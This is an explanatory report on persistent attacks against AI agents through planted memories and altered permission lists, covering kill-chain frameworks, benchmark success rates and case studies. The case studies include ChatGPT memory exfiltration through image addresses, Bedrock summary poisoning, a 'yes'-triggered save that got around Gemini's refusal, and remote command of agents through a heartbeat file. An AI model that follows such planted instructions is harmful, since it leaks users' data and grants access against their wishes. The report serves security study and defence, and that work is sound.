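# Persistent compromise of AI agents through planted memories and altered trust lists, and the economics that favour the attacker

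## What does it mean for an attacker to gain lasting access to an AI agent?

In a persistent compromise of an AI agent, a single successful manipulation keeps affecting what the agent does after the task in which it happened has ended. The attacker places text where the agent will read it, in an email or on a web page. The text leads the agent to change something it will use again, either a note in its long-term memory or a setting that controls what it may do without asking its user. The attacker doesn't need to log in to anything or break any software. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on commercial products since 2024.

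### Agents, harnesses and sessions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are software functions for tasks such as reading an inbox, editing a file or running a command. The model itself only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool. A program around the model, called the harness, checks the request, runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code runs a series of checks each time the model requests a tool, and any of them can settle whether the call goes ahead.

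The harness also assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the results of earlier tool calls. The harness discards this context at the end of each session, which is a single conversation or task. According to Anthropic, every Claude Code session begins with a "fresh context window". With only this context, users would have to explain the same preferences in each session. Developers therefore add memory, which is stored text that the model reads again in later sessions. Memory can hold facts about the user, summaries of past work, the model's own notes, and files of instructions.

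Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, reduce the cycle to two lines:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_t is the memory content after session t, τ_t is the record of that session, and x_t is the user's request. U is whatever the software does to turn a session into memory, such as extracting facts and merging them with older notes. ρ looks up stored text, and the harness gives the result, c_t, to the model along with the new request. The record τ_t includes what the tools returned, so the input to U includes any stranger's email that a tool returned.

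### Why an email can work as an instruction

Suppose an agent handles the mail and billing of a small firm. An email arrives with a hidden sentence that tells the agent to forward the current invoice to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail, the harness fetches the email and adds it to the same stream of text that holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model works out its next step from the whole stream, so it may carry out the hidden sentence as if the user had typed it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, where the model follows instructions hidden in content that the agent reads.

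Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they cannot reliably tell instructions from trusted people apart from data that came from elsewhere, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Both attacks work because commands and data travel together. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. For language models, developers can mark untrusted passages and train the model to give them less weight, but the paper describes that kind of defence as resting on "learned compliance rather than structural isolation". It makes an injection less likely to work but does not rule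 it out.

An attacker may have to send the same email more than once, because a model's output, unlike a database's, can vary for the same input. But one poisoned page can reach every user whose agent fetches it, so the number of targets can grow without more work for the attacker.

### One invoice or every invoice

Suppose the injection works and the agent forwards the invoice. When the user closes the session, the harness discards the context, and the email has no further influence unless the agent opens it again. To get another invoice, the attacker has to send a new email and succeed again.

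The attacker could also reword the hidden sentence slightly to present forwarding as something the user wants. Yang and colleagues, who give this example, point out that memory may store this as a user preference, and the agent may then apply it to all future invoices, long after the original email has dropped out of its context. In their notation, the attacker interferes with one τ, and the effect may appear in any later c.

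That stored preference is a foothold, a change planted by an attacker that survives the session in which the agent made it. An activation is a later session in which the foothold changes what the agent does. Dwell time is how long the foothold lasts before someone removes it or it stops working. A foothold can have a long dwell time but few activations. At a firm that bills once a quarter, for example, a planted invoice preference might stay in memory for months and activate only two or three times.

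A poisoned email that stays in the mailbox gives the attacker a weaker form of lasting access. The agent itself is unchanged, and deleting the email ends the attacker's access, but until then the agent may search the mailbox and read the same text again. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, because the attack resumes only if the agent retrieves the email. In what they call retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction is stored in the product's own long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories" or the "saved information" in Google's Gemini. They consider reactivation guaranteed in that case, because the instruction enters every later conversation.

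A planted memory is guaranteed to reach the model in products that load their whole memory at the start of each conversation, but not in general. Yang and colleagues treat retrieval as a search that depends on the user's request. In such a system, a planted preference about invoices may be retrieved when the user mentions billing but not when the user books a flight. Even when the model is certain to read the memory again, it still has to act on it for the attack to work.

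### Text the model reads, settings the harness enforces

Memory affects an agent's behaviour only through the model. The harness passes the stored text to the model, which may follow all of it, part of it or none of it. Anthropic's documentation describes memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that when two stored instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

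A trust list, by contrast, is a stored setting, enforced by the harness, that names the commands, tools, sites, folders or people the agent may use or believe without asking. In Claude Code, a user typically builds one up through approval prompts. The harness shows a prompt before the agent runs an unfamiliar command, and one of the options is to approve and not ask again. For a command, that choice writes a rule to a settings file, and the harness then runs matching commands without a prompt, including in future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Other rules force a prompt or forbid an action outright, and the forbidding rules take precedence. The harness applies all of these rules whatever text the model produces. Anthropic describes them as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Course slides from UT Austin describe permission systems in general as determining what an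 agent can touch and when it must ask, and match settings in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to both functions.

Instruction files are memory, because the harness only copies their contents into the context. Examples are CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads at the start of each session; AGENTS.md, a similar file that several coding agents share; and SOUL.md, which holds the character and standing habits of the open-source agent OpenClaw. These files are easy to mistake for configuration because they apply across sessions and often sit beside the settings files. A line in CLAUDE.md against publishing code makes the agent less likely to publish code, whereas a rule in the settings blocks the command.

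The harness enforces a rule about a command by comparing text, so calling the same program in another form can bypass the rule. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The harness still handles rules predictably, which matters a good deal to an attacker.

In the invoice example, the billing agent's harness might keep a list of addresses to which the agent may send mail without confirmation. If an attacker plants only the preference, the attack depends each time on the model following it and the user approving mail to an address they have never seen. Adding the attacker's address to the list permanently removes the need for approval, but the model still needs an instruction to send invoices there. If the attacker makes both changes, the planted memory supplies that instruction, and the agent can follow it without asking the user. The two changes need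 different repairs, because training the model to disregard suspicious preferences would weaken the planted memory but leave the address on the list.

### How the security frameworks classify the two forms

A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages of an intrusion, which defenders use to look for a place to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide a promptware attack into seven stages. The first is initial access, when the email's text enters the model's context. The second is privilege escalation, which means getting past the model's training or standing instructions and is usually called jailbreaking. In the third, reconnaissance, the prompt makes the model identify the tools and data it can reach. An ordinary intruder does this before breaking in, but here it happens afterwards. Persistence is the fourth stage. In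 the fifth, command and control, the attacker sends the agent new orders from outside. The sixth is lateral movement to other agents, users or applications. The last is actions on objective, which in the example means invoices leaving the firm.

Attackers can skip stages. Stealing one invoice takes them more or less straight from the first stage to the last, and only command and control requires persistence. Persistence saves the attacker work, because without it they must inject the instruction again for every interaction.

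The paper applies this scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Persistence appears in none of the three from 2023, in five of the twelve from 2024 by the paper's own table, and in twelve of the 21 since then. The cases are prominent, and many are researchers' demonstrations, so the rise is better evidence of what researchers have achieved than of harm to victims. Only six of the 36 have the stronger kind of persistence, which doesn't depend on retrieval. One of the six is an attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that changed a setting so that the agent stopped asking before it ran commands. Under the distinction above, this is a trust-list attack, but it has the same label in the kill chain as a poisoned ChatGPT memory.

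OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, also groups the two forms together. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced ten categories of risk, and the sixth, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". The single stolen invoice falls under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI01 with an email that makes an assistant send out old correspondence when the user only wanted a summary, and ASI06 with text planted in Gemini's memory that still skews its answers weeks later.

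OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by the co-lead for ASI06, extends the ASI06 category to configuration files and hooks, scripts that the harness runs automatically at set moments. It does so because of a case from Cisco, whose researchers found that a developer who copied a project, let Claude Code help with it and approved the installation of some missing packages could end up with attacker text in the agent's memory and changes to its hooks. These changes affected other projects and survived a reboot. Claude Code at the time also placed user memories inside the system prompt, where they carried extra authority. Anthropic stopped doing this after Cisco reported the problem. A single category is convenient for people responding to an attack that reaches both memory and settings, but it is less useful for choosing a defence.

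*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists tampering with an agent's memory separately from tampering with its configuration. "AI Agent Context Poisoning" has "Memory" as a subdivision, while "Modify AI Agent Configuration" covers switching off the controls that require human approval. Both entries are rated "Demonstrated", one grade below "Realized", the rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. MITRE's division does not quite match the one between settings that software enforces and text that the model reads and may fail to follow. MITRE counts changes to the system prompt as configuration, though a system prompt is text of this kind, and an attacker's edit to CLAUDE.md could plausibly fall under either entry.

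### Two claims about lasting access

The case for treating footholds as a separate danger rests on two claims. The first is that an injection that succeeds once can keep working in later sessions without further action by the attacker. The second is that this gives the attacker a favourable return on effort. Suppose, for illustration, that one email in fifty succeeds. Without a foothold, the attacker needs to send an average of fifty emails for each invoice. With a foothold, fifty emails might be enough for every invoice until somebody deletes the planted preference.

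The inference needs testing as much as its premise and conclusion do. Planting a preference may be harder than stealing one invoice, because the text has to survive whatever U does to it, be retrieved at a moment useful to the attacker, and get past the model and the harness each time. A stored preference is also evidence that the user can find.

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Yang and colleagues report both the share of test runs in which the planted text affects at least one later session and the share of all later tasks that it affects. If every run has ten later tasks and the planted text affects exactly one of them, the rate is 100 per cent on the first measure and 10 per cent on the second.

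An attack's success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. An adaptive attack, which the attacker has revised using knowledge of the defence, can succeed where a stock attack fails, so a defence tested only against stock attacks has not been tested thoroughly. Many of the proposed defences depend on provenance, a record of which source each stored item came from. Without that record, a harness that finds "forward all invoices" in memory cannot determine whether the instruction came from the user or from an email.

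## How does a planted instruction enter memory and act later?

A planted instruction has to pass three stages before it does any harm. The software around the model must write it to memory, a later session must bring it back, and the model must then act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give each stage a letter:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

W is the writer, which turns a session into new memory entries. R is the retriever, which selects stored entries for a later request. G is the generator, the language model that produces the reply or action y. M and M′ are the memory before and after the write. U is what the user supplies in the first session, namely a question and any attached or linked content, and U′ is the user's request in the later session. (In the MemoryDojo notation above, U stood for the memory update, which is W's job here.)

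Pulipaka and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the attached or linked content and cannot see the memory, change it directly or take part in the later conversation. The attack succeeds only if W stores the planted entry, R selects it for U′, and y serves the attacker's goal instead of the user's. If W never stores a planted invoice preference, the preference disappears with the session. If W stores it but R never selects it, it has no effect, and even if R selects it, G may not follow it.

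Suppose W stores 90 per cent of planted entries, R selects half of those, and G acts on half of what it receives. The attack then succeeds 22.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5), a quarter of the write rate. The rates can be multiplied only if each is measured on just the cases that passed the previous stage.

### How text gets into memory

ChatGPT gives its model a tool for saving memories. The same model also reads strangers' web pages, so an attacker who can steer it can also steer what it asks the harness to save.

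Mem0, an open-source memory system, uses an external manager, a separate process that reads the exchange and extracts facts worth keeping. The assistant never requests a write, so training it to refuse suspicious requests does not by itself protect the memory. But the manager may drop the attacker's text. For all six models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, their main attack planted memories less often through an external manager than through a memory tool.

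Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can summarise each session when it ends and store the summary. Agents such as OpenClaw can edit the files that hold their memory, identity and standing instructions.

The more the software rewrites a session before storing it, the less likely an instruction is to survive intact. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), who are separate from the MemoryDojo team, found that their attack worked in about 77 per cent of later rounds when the agent stored raw history, but about 12 per cent when it stored written reflections.

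### Four channels and nine weaknesses

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort writes by what starts them and what determines their content. They find four channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
- **System prompt.** The developer's standing instructions ask the agent to keep whatever seems relevant, and the model judges incoming text against that rule.
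- **Compaction.** The context fills up or the session ends, and the model condenses the history into a lasting record.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a task it has finished into a skill, a stored set of steps that it can follow next time.

Of the four channels, only explicit instruction requires the planted text to look like a command. In the other three, the model infers what is worth keeping, so an attacker can plant a false statement that looks useful. Dash and colleagues consider skills the most damaging target, because a skill directly governs what the agent does, while a stored fact only informs its reasoning.

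They trace the channels' exposure to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source said what. Two more are in the developer's prompts, where the rules about what to store are vague and the compaction prompts do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources.

The remaining five weaknesses are in the system's design. Once the system decides to store an entry, it stores it without checking it. Text from every source shares one context. An attacker can make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the planted text is still in view. The system adds new skills to memory without inspecting them. An agent that refines its own skills treats each run without an error as confirmation, so later versions build on a planted step.

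These nine problems are related. Dash and colleagues describe the failure to inspect skills as structurally equivalent to the failure to check other writes, and a model could more easily attribute statements to their sources if the sources did not share a context. But repairing one channel can leave the others open. For example, a harness that blocks a document's explicit request to save a note may still summarise that document into memory later.

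### Six kinds of attack, and how often they worked

Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack on these channels. To measure the attacks, they built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent encounters planted text during an ordinary task, such as handling email or running a script. A language model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Next, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the language model checks whether the response reflects the planted entry.

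They ran the benchmark on OpenClaw and on Nous Research's agent HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the percentage of test cases in which the instruction reached memory, and "acted on" is the percentage of stored instructions that affected the later session.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: stored | HERMES: acted on |
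|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A direct request to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Conditional command | A request that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Salience-driven compaction | One claim repeated until a summary treats it as important | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Policy-conformant fact | A false fact that looks worth keeping | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
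| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Skill procedure | A harmful step inside a task that becomes a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

Across both agents, Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent and an average retrieval success rate of 41.05 per cent. "Attack success" means only that W stored the instruction. "Retrieval success" covers R and G together, because the judge looks at what the agent did. It excludes every case in which the write failed.

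Multiplying the two rates class by class gives roughly 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. Multiplying the two averages instead gives about 21 per cent, which is far from either agent's figure. On OpenClaw, the conditional command reached memory almost four times as often as the explicit one, but the agent acted on it much less often, so the two commands succeeded in about 9 and 8 per cent of all attempts.

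*Memory poisoning in AI agents* (Schneider, 2026) describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used a conditional command on Google's Gemini. Gemini refused to save memories when the instruction came from a document it was reading. Rehberger therefore wrote a document that instructed Gemini to save the memory later, when the user next said something like "yes". Gemini treated that reply as the user's authorisation. Google rated the impact as low because the user has to supply the trigger word, but Schneider objects that such words come up in nearly every conversation. MPBench cannot settle the disagreement because its conditional test cases already include the user's reply.

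### Why eager memory is easier to exploit

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to write and read memory more freely are easier to poison. HERMES has a permissive rule about what to keep, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which hostile text easily reaches. These design differences matter most when an attack plants false facts and contains no command. OpenClaw stored 8.3 per cent of those facts, while HERMES stored 64.5 per cent.

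HERMES and OpenClaw also read memory differently. HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model sees a planted entry in every later session. OpenClaw's model sees stored entries only if it calls a search tool.

The explanation is plausible, since every extra write or read gives the attacker another opportunity, but two agents are weak evidence for a general rule. HERMES and OpenClaw differ in several respects, and Dash and colleagues did not vary eagerness alone within one agent. They also tested only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark put the planted text in a block labelled as external data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. The comparison is better evidence that design matters a great deal than of how much any one setting contributes. Caution also has a real drawback, because the same eagerness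 helps an agent with long projects.

### What retrieval and use require

In products that search their memory instead of loading all of it, the software typically converts each entry and the user's request into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then returns the entries nearest the request. A separate model can also select the entries. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested such a model, it returned the planted memory for at least 90 per cent of related requests and at most 18 per cent of unrelated ones.

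An attacker can make a planted instruction more likely to be retrieved without seeing the victim's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues reworded planted memories to resemble requests that a user was likely to make. Yang, He and colleagues surrounded the instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that a note planted during a shopping task could be retrieved when the user was booking a flight.

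The way a system stores and returns text can still defeat the attack by accident. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, describes a banking test with Graphiti, which stores whole episodes but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. Graphiti kept the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned left out the instruction.

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute most successes at the last stage to what they call "contextual assimilation", in which the model takes the planted memory for a helpful preference or a requirement of the job and follows it while still doing what the user asked. For example, an agent that sends an invoice to the customer and a copy to the attacker appears to the user to have done its work. The model can more easily ignore a memory unrelated to the task, so relevance helps the attacker with G as well as with R earlier.

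### ChatGPT, 2024: a memory that leaked every conversation

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red in September 2024, documents an early demonstration of the whole sequence in a commercial product, the ChatGPT app for macOS. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document, hidden text there led the model to call its memory tool and save an instruction to send all future conversations to the attacker. Because ChatGPT included its memories in each new chat, the attacker did not need to arrange for the instruction to be retrieved.

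The attack sent the stolen text out through image requests. To display an image, an app requests it from a web address, which can carry extra text. The planted memory made ChatGPT put the user's messages and its own replies into the address of an image on the attacker's server. Each request delivered another piece of the conversation, and the image could be invisible, so the user noticed nothing.

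Rehberger had reported the image route to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check on such addresses, but only to the web version, and the macOS app later shipped without it. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June he demonstrated the two combined, and in September OpenAI released a fix in version 1.2024.247.

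The fix closed the image route in the app, but websites and documents could still plant memories, as Rehberger pointed out at the time. In the notation above, W and R worked as before, and OpenAI had removed one harmful thing that G could do with the result. In *ZombieAgent*, a later report by the security company Radware, instructions in a shared file again entered ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each of the user's questions.

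### Amazon Bedrock, 2025: an attack on the summary

An attacker can also succeed without the agent doing anything suspicious in the session when the instruction is planted. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, demonstrates this with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book trips and read web pages, and it used Amazon's default prompts.

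Bedrock's summariser receives a transcript of the session, with markers showing where the conversation begins and ends. The transcript includes tool output, such as the text of any page the agent read. Unit 42 made a page about national parks with hidden text that imitated the markers, so part of the page appeared to be outside the conversation, among the summariser's own instructions.

The user asked about the page and got a normal answer, because the hidden text was aimed at the summariser and unrelated to the question. When the session ended, the summary contained the attacker's instructions under an invented topic heading, next to an accurate account of the user's plans. Bedrock placed that summary among the system instructions of later sessions. When the user booked a trip several days later, the agent made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server, by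 adding them to a web address it opened with its page-reading tool.

No patch followed, and Unit 42 does not consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon said customers can prevent it by turning on existing protections, a screening prompt and a filter called Guardrails. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off for the demonstration. It accepts Amazon's assessment but does not describe a run with the protections on, so the demonstration shows that the attack works on a minimally protected agent, but not how often it would succeed against a protected one. If a customer kept summaries for the maximum period, the planted text could have stayed in memory for 365 days.

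### From a fixed instruction to remote control

A planted memory can normally do only what its text describes. An attacker who planted an instruction to send copies of invoices, for example, cannot later get the payroll without planting something new. This limit disappears if the memory tells the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds on a page the attacker controls. The attacker can then change the agent's instructions at any time by editing the page, without changing the memory. This is the command-and-control stage in Brodt and colleagues' kill chain.

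Rehberger built such a system within weeks of the SpAIware fix and disclosed it to OpenAI in early October 2024. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, ChatGPT reads a poisoned page once and saves an instruction to check for new orders whenever a conversation begins. The orders were on GitHub, a code-sharing site that OpenAI's address check permitted. By posting new text there, Rehberger changed the name that ChatGPT had stored for the user and made it generate an image based on false memories. He also found other permitted addresses through which data could leave, so the September fix did not stop this version.

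Controlling an agent remotely through a web page has drawbacks for the attacker. The agent needs web access, the page has to stay online, and every visit leaves a trace that leads back to the page. Each new instruction is also more outside text that the model may refuse to follow.

By March 2026 the same approach worked on agents that run without waiting for a user. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes a server that sends plain-English tasks to compromised agents, including OpenClaw. The attack on OpenClaw added a line to HEARTBEAT.md, an instruction file that the agent reads every 30 minutes by default. NanoClaw, a smaller agent, has no such file, so the attack added a scheduled task instead. In both cases the harness reloads the instruction on a timer, so the attacker no longer depends on what the user asks.

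The attacker's control was far from complete. Compromised agents sometimes carried out only part of an order, and one eventually stopped following the planted instructions altogether. Another discovered the change to its heartbeat file while summarising the day's notes. Rehberger notes that users often assign the heartbeat to a cheaper, weaker model, which makes the agent less likely to notice.

### How one planted memory becomes several

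An agent that acts on a planted memory usually leaves a record of what it did, and that record may enter its memory too. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob cannot log in. A planted log entry states that Bob is a verified administrator who should receive higher privileges. The agent grants them and notes in its memory that Bob has administrator access. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests more because of that note.

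The note is accurate, since Bob now has the access. The agent wrote it itself, and it contains none of the attacker's wording. Deleting the log entry does not remove the note, and a provenance record that goes back only one step would show the agent as the note's source.

Yang and colleagues call this propagation, in contrast to persistence, where the original entry stays in memory. To tell them apart, the MemoryDojo benchmark compares the memory before and after the session in which the planted text arrived. It counts persistence if a later search returns an entry from that session, and propagation if the search returns an entry that a subsequent session created or rewrote. MemoryDojo also leaves retrieved memories out of the record passed to the writer, so a copy has to come from what the agent did or said, or from what its tools returned.

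Copies of the planted instruction appeared in all five memory systems, and they were retrieved more often with the original than alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Their tuned attacks produced more copies and more compliance, but stronger wording could explain both.

An attacker can also write an instruction that makes the agent keep copying it back into memory. Some agents keep a sliding window of recent text and discard the oldest part as new text arrives, which would normally soon remove a planted instruction. In *Zombie Agents*, the planted instruction was to revisit the attacker's page. Each visit put the same text back at the recent end of the window, and it was still there after more than 20 rounds, when ordinary injections had vanished. The attacker can also use the page to deliver new orders.

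Yang, He and colleagues also report copying in searchable memory, with about 240 stored copies compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. The agent had completed 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to poisoned pages, so these totals do not show how far an instruction would spread after a single exposure. The sliding-window test gives better evidence of renewal, although it also relied on repeated exposure, with three rounds at the start.

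## How often does planting a memory work in controlled tests?

In tests published during 2026, researchers planted false memories in some agents almost every time they tried, but those memories were much less reliable at changing what the agents did later. A planted memory can influence an agent on most related tasks and have almost no effect on unrelated ones. It also competes with everything else in the user's memory.

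### How often an agent stores the text

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage with 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document with a false memory an attacker might want to plant. The documents included news articles, court decisions, source code and emails. In 500 pairs, the "behaviour" cases, the memory was a claim about the user's tastes, opinions or circumstances, such as a favourite brand or a diagnosis of diabetes. In the other 200, the "agent action" cases, it described a habit that would make an agent misuse its tools, for example by copying data to an outsider. A write counted as a success only if a second language model classified the stored entry as keeping the attacker's meaning.

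The researchers used one template for all the false memories. They had a language model propose versions, try them on a small stand-in model and revise them after a critique of each failure. They kept the version that did best in further trials on two Claude models, then used it against six other models. An attacker with such a template does not need to tailor it to each document or know anything about the victim.

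When the models had their own tool for saving memories, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8 per cent of behaviour cases and 91.5 per cent of agent-action cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2 per cent of behaviour cases and 6.5 per cent of agent-action cases. The other four models ranged from 88.6 to 99.4 per cent in behaviour cases and from 67.0 to 97.0 per cent in agent-action cases.

Much of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 comes from the software around the model. For 100 of the cases, Pulipaka and colleagues ran each of three models inside imitations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting an uploaded document. GPT-5.5 stored 97 per cent of the false memories in the ChatGPT-style setup, 3 per cent in the Claude-style one and 1 per cent in the Gemini-style one. Sonnet 4.6 stored 36 per cent in the Claude-style setup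 and 77 per cent in the ChatGPT-style one.

Unlike the ChatGPT-style prompt, the Claude-style prompt warns about malicious memories, which may explain part of the effect. But the swap changed the whole setup, so it can't show how much the warning contributed. Some of Sonnet's caution also comes from the model itself. Even in the ChatGPT-style setup, Sonnet stored 56 per cent of the agent-action memories, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.5.

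The write rate also depends on how the attack is worded. In a side test with 30 cases, the average write rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent across five styles of request. An attack from earlier work, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded in 4.2 per cent of behaviour cases on GPT-5.5. A low write rate in a published test may therefore mean only that the testers used a weak attack.

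A high rate can also have an ordinary cause. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested personal assistants that process emails and calendar invitations as they arrive. They combined five existing memory designs with four models, gave each assistant a simulated working week to remember, and then sent it a misleading message, such as an email falsely announcing that a colleague's address had changed. Across 16 scenarios, each run five times, the assistants stored the attacker's content about 98 per cent of the time.

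Most of these designs keep nearly everything they receive, so no model had to judge the message worth saving. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the material before storing it, fell below 100 per cent. The 98 per cent mainly measures how little these assistants filter, whereas the rates for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet measure how often a model chose to save the message.

### How often a stored memory changes what the agent does

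Pulipaka and colleagues placed 400 of the false memories in storage for every model before testing the later stages, because Sonnet had stored very few itself. They then opened new sessions without the original document. The sessions for behaviour memories were conversations of three to six turns, and those for agent actions were tasks in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw. Half of the new requests concerned the same subject as the planted memory.

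The language model that selected memories for each session picked the planted one for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests but only 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. Embedding search was less selective with agent-action memories. It returned five entries from a store of 40 to 60, and the planted one was among them at least 98 per cent of the time, even for unrelated requests. Requests to an agent tend to resemble one another, and the planted habits resembled them too.

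Once the planted memory was in its context, the model responded to related requests as the attacker wanted in 42 to 85 per cent of conversations and 60 to 89 per cent of agent tasks. For unrelated requests, the ranges were 0 to 6 per cent for conversations and 6 to 17 per cent for agent tasks. The paper's introduction describes 60 to 89 per cent as the rate at which agents retrieve planted memories, but the results section shows it is the rate at which they act on those memories after retrieval.

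The conversation figures count any detectable influence, but on every model the memory shaped the substance of most of the affected answers. Among the agent tasks, every model was most likely to follow memories that called for leaking data. But these were the hardest agent-action memories to plant in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a test that measured only whether memories could be planted would have ranked them among the lesser dangers.

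Torres and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of their planted memories changed the assistant's behaviour. They wrote each message with a particular later request in mind and then tested that request, so their figure is best compared with the rates for related requests. They describe activation as measured after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be somewhat lower.

### The whole attack

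For five of the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same cases through all three stages. The table gives the results for related requests, with 100 cases in each row. Each percentage under "retrieved" and "used" is out of the cases that passed the previous stage.

| Model | Type of memory | Stored (%) | Retrieved (%) | Used (%) | Whole attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Behaviour | 94.0 | 95.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
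| GPT-5.5 | Behaviour | 100.0 | 95.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Behaviour | 72.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Behaviour | 92.0 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Behaviour | 99.0 | 94.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent action | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent action | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent action | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
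| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent action | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Agent action | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 |

A model that stores fewer false memories can still be more vulnerable to the full attack. Sonnet stored far fewer false preferences than GPT-5.4, but the full attack worked on it more often because it was much more likely to use the ones it stored.

For agent actions, Sonnet's protection came almost entirely from not saving the planted memories. It stored three of the 100 and then acted on all three. In the larger test, where the researchers put the memories in storage themselves, Sonnet acted on 60 per cent of those it received with related tasks. Rarely saving planted memories would therefore be little help against an attacker who reaches the storage by another route, such as the software installation in the Cisco case.

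When a request was unrelated to the planted memory, the whole attack succeeded in at most 1 per cent of behaviour cases and 5 per cent of agent-action cases. For products that load every memory into every session, the estimates rise to at most 5 and 11 per cent. How often a planted memory affects a real user therefore depends heavily on what share of that user's requests are related to it, which the study did not measure. If one request in ten were related, the 73.9 per cent success rate for behaviour on Gemini would fall to about 7 per cent of all requests.

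Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the writing stage by hand on four products' public websites, with 25 cases each. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, Kimi 22 and Gemini 16. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not save memories, and sometimes reported saving one that did not appear in the user's list.

The researchers used only cases that had already worked on the same model in their imitation of the product, so these figures are not success rates for a fresh attack on a live product. A perfect imitation would have given 25 out of 25 each time. The results are good evidence that the imitations of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi were realistic, and weaker evidence that the imitation of Gemini was.

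### One exposure followed through many later tasks

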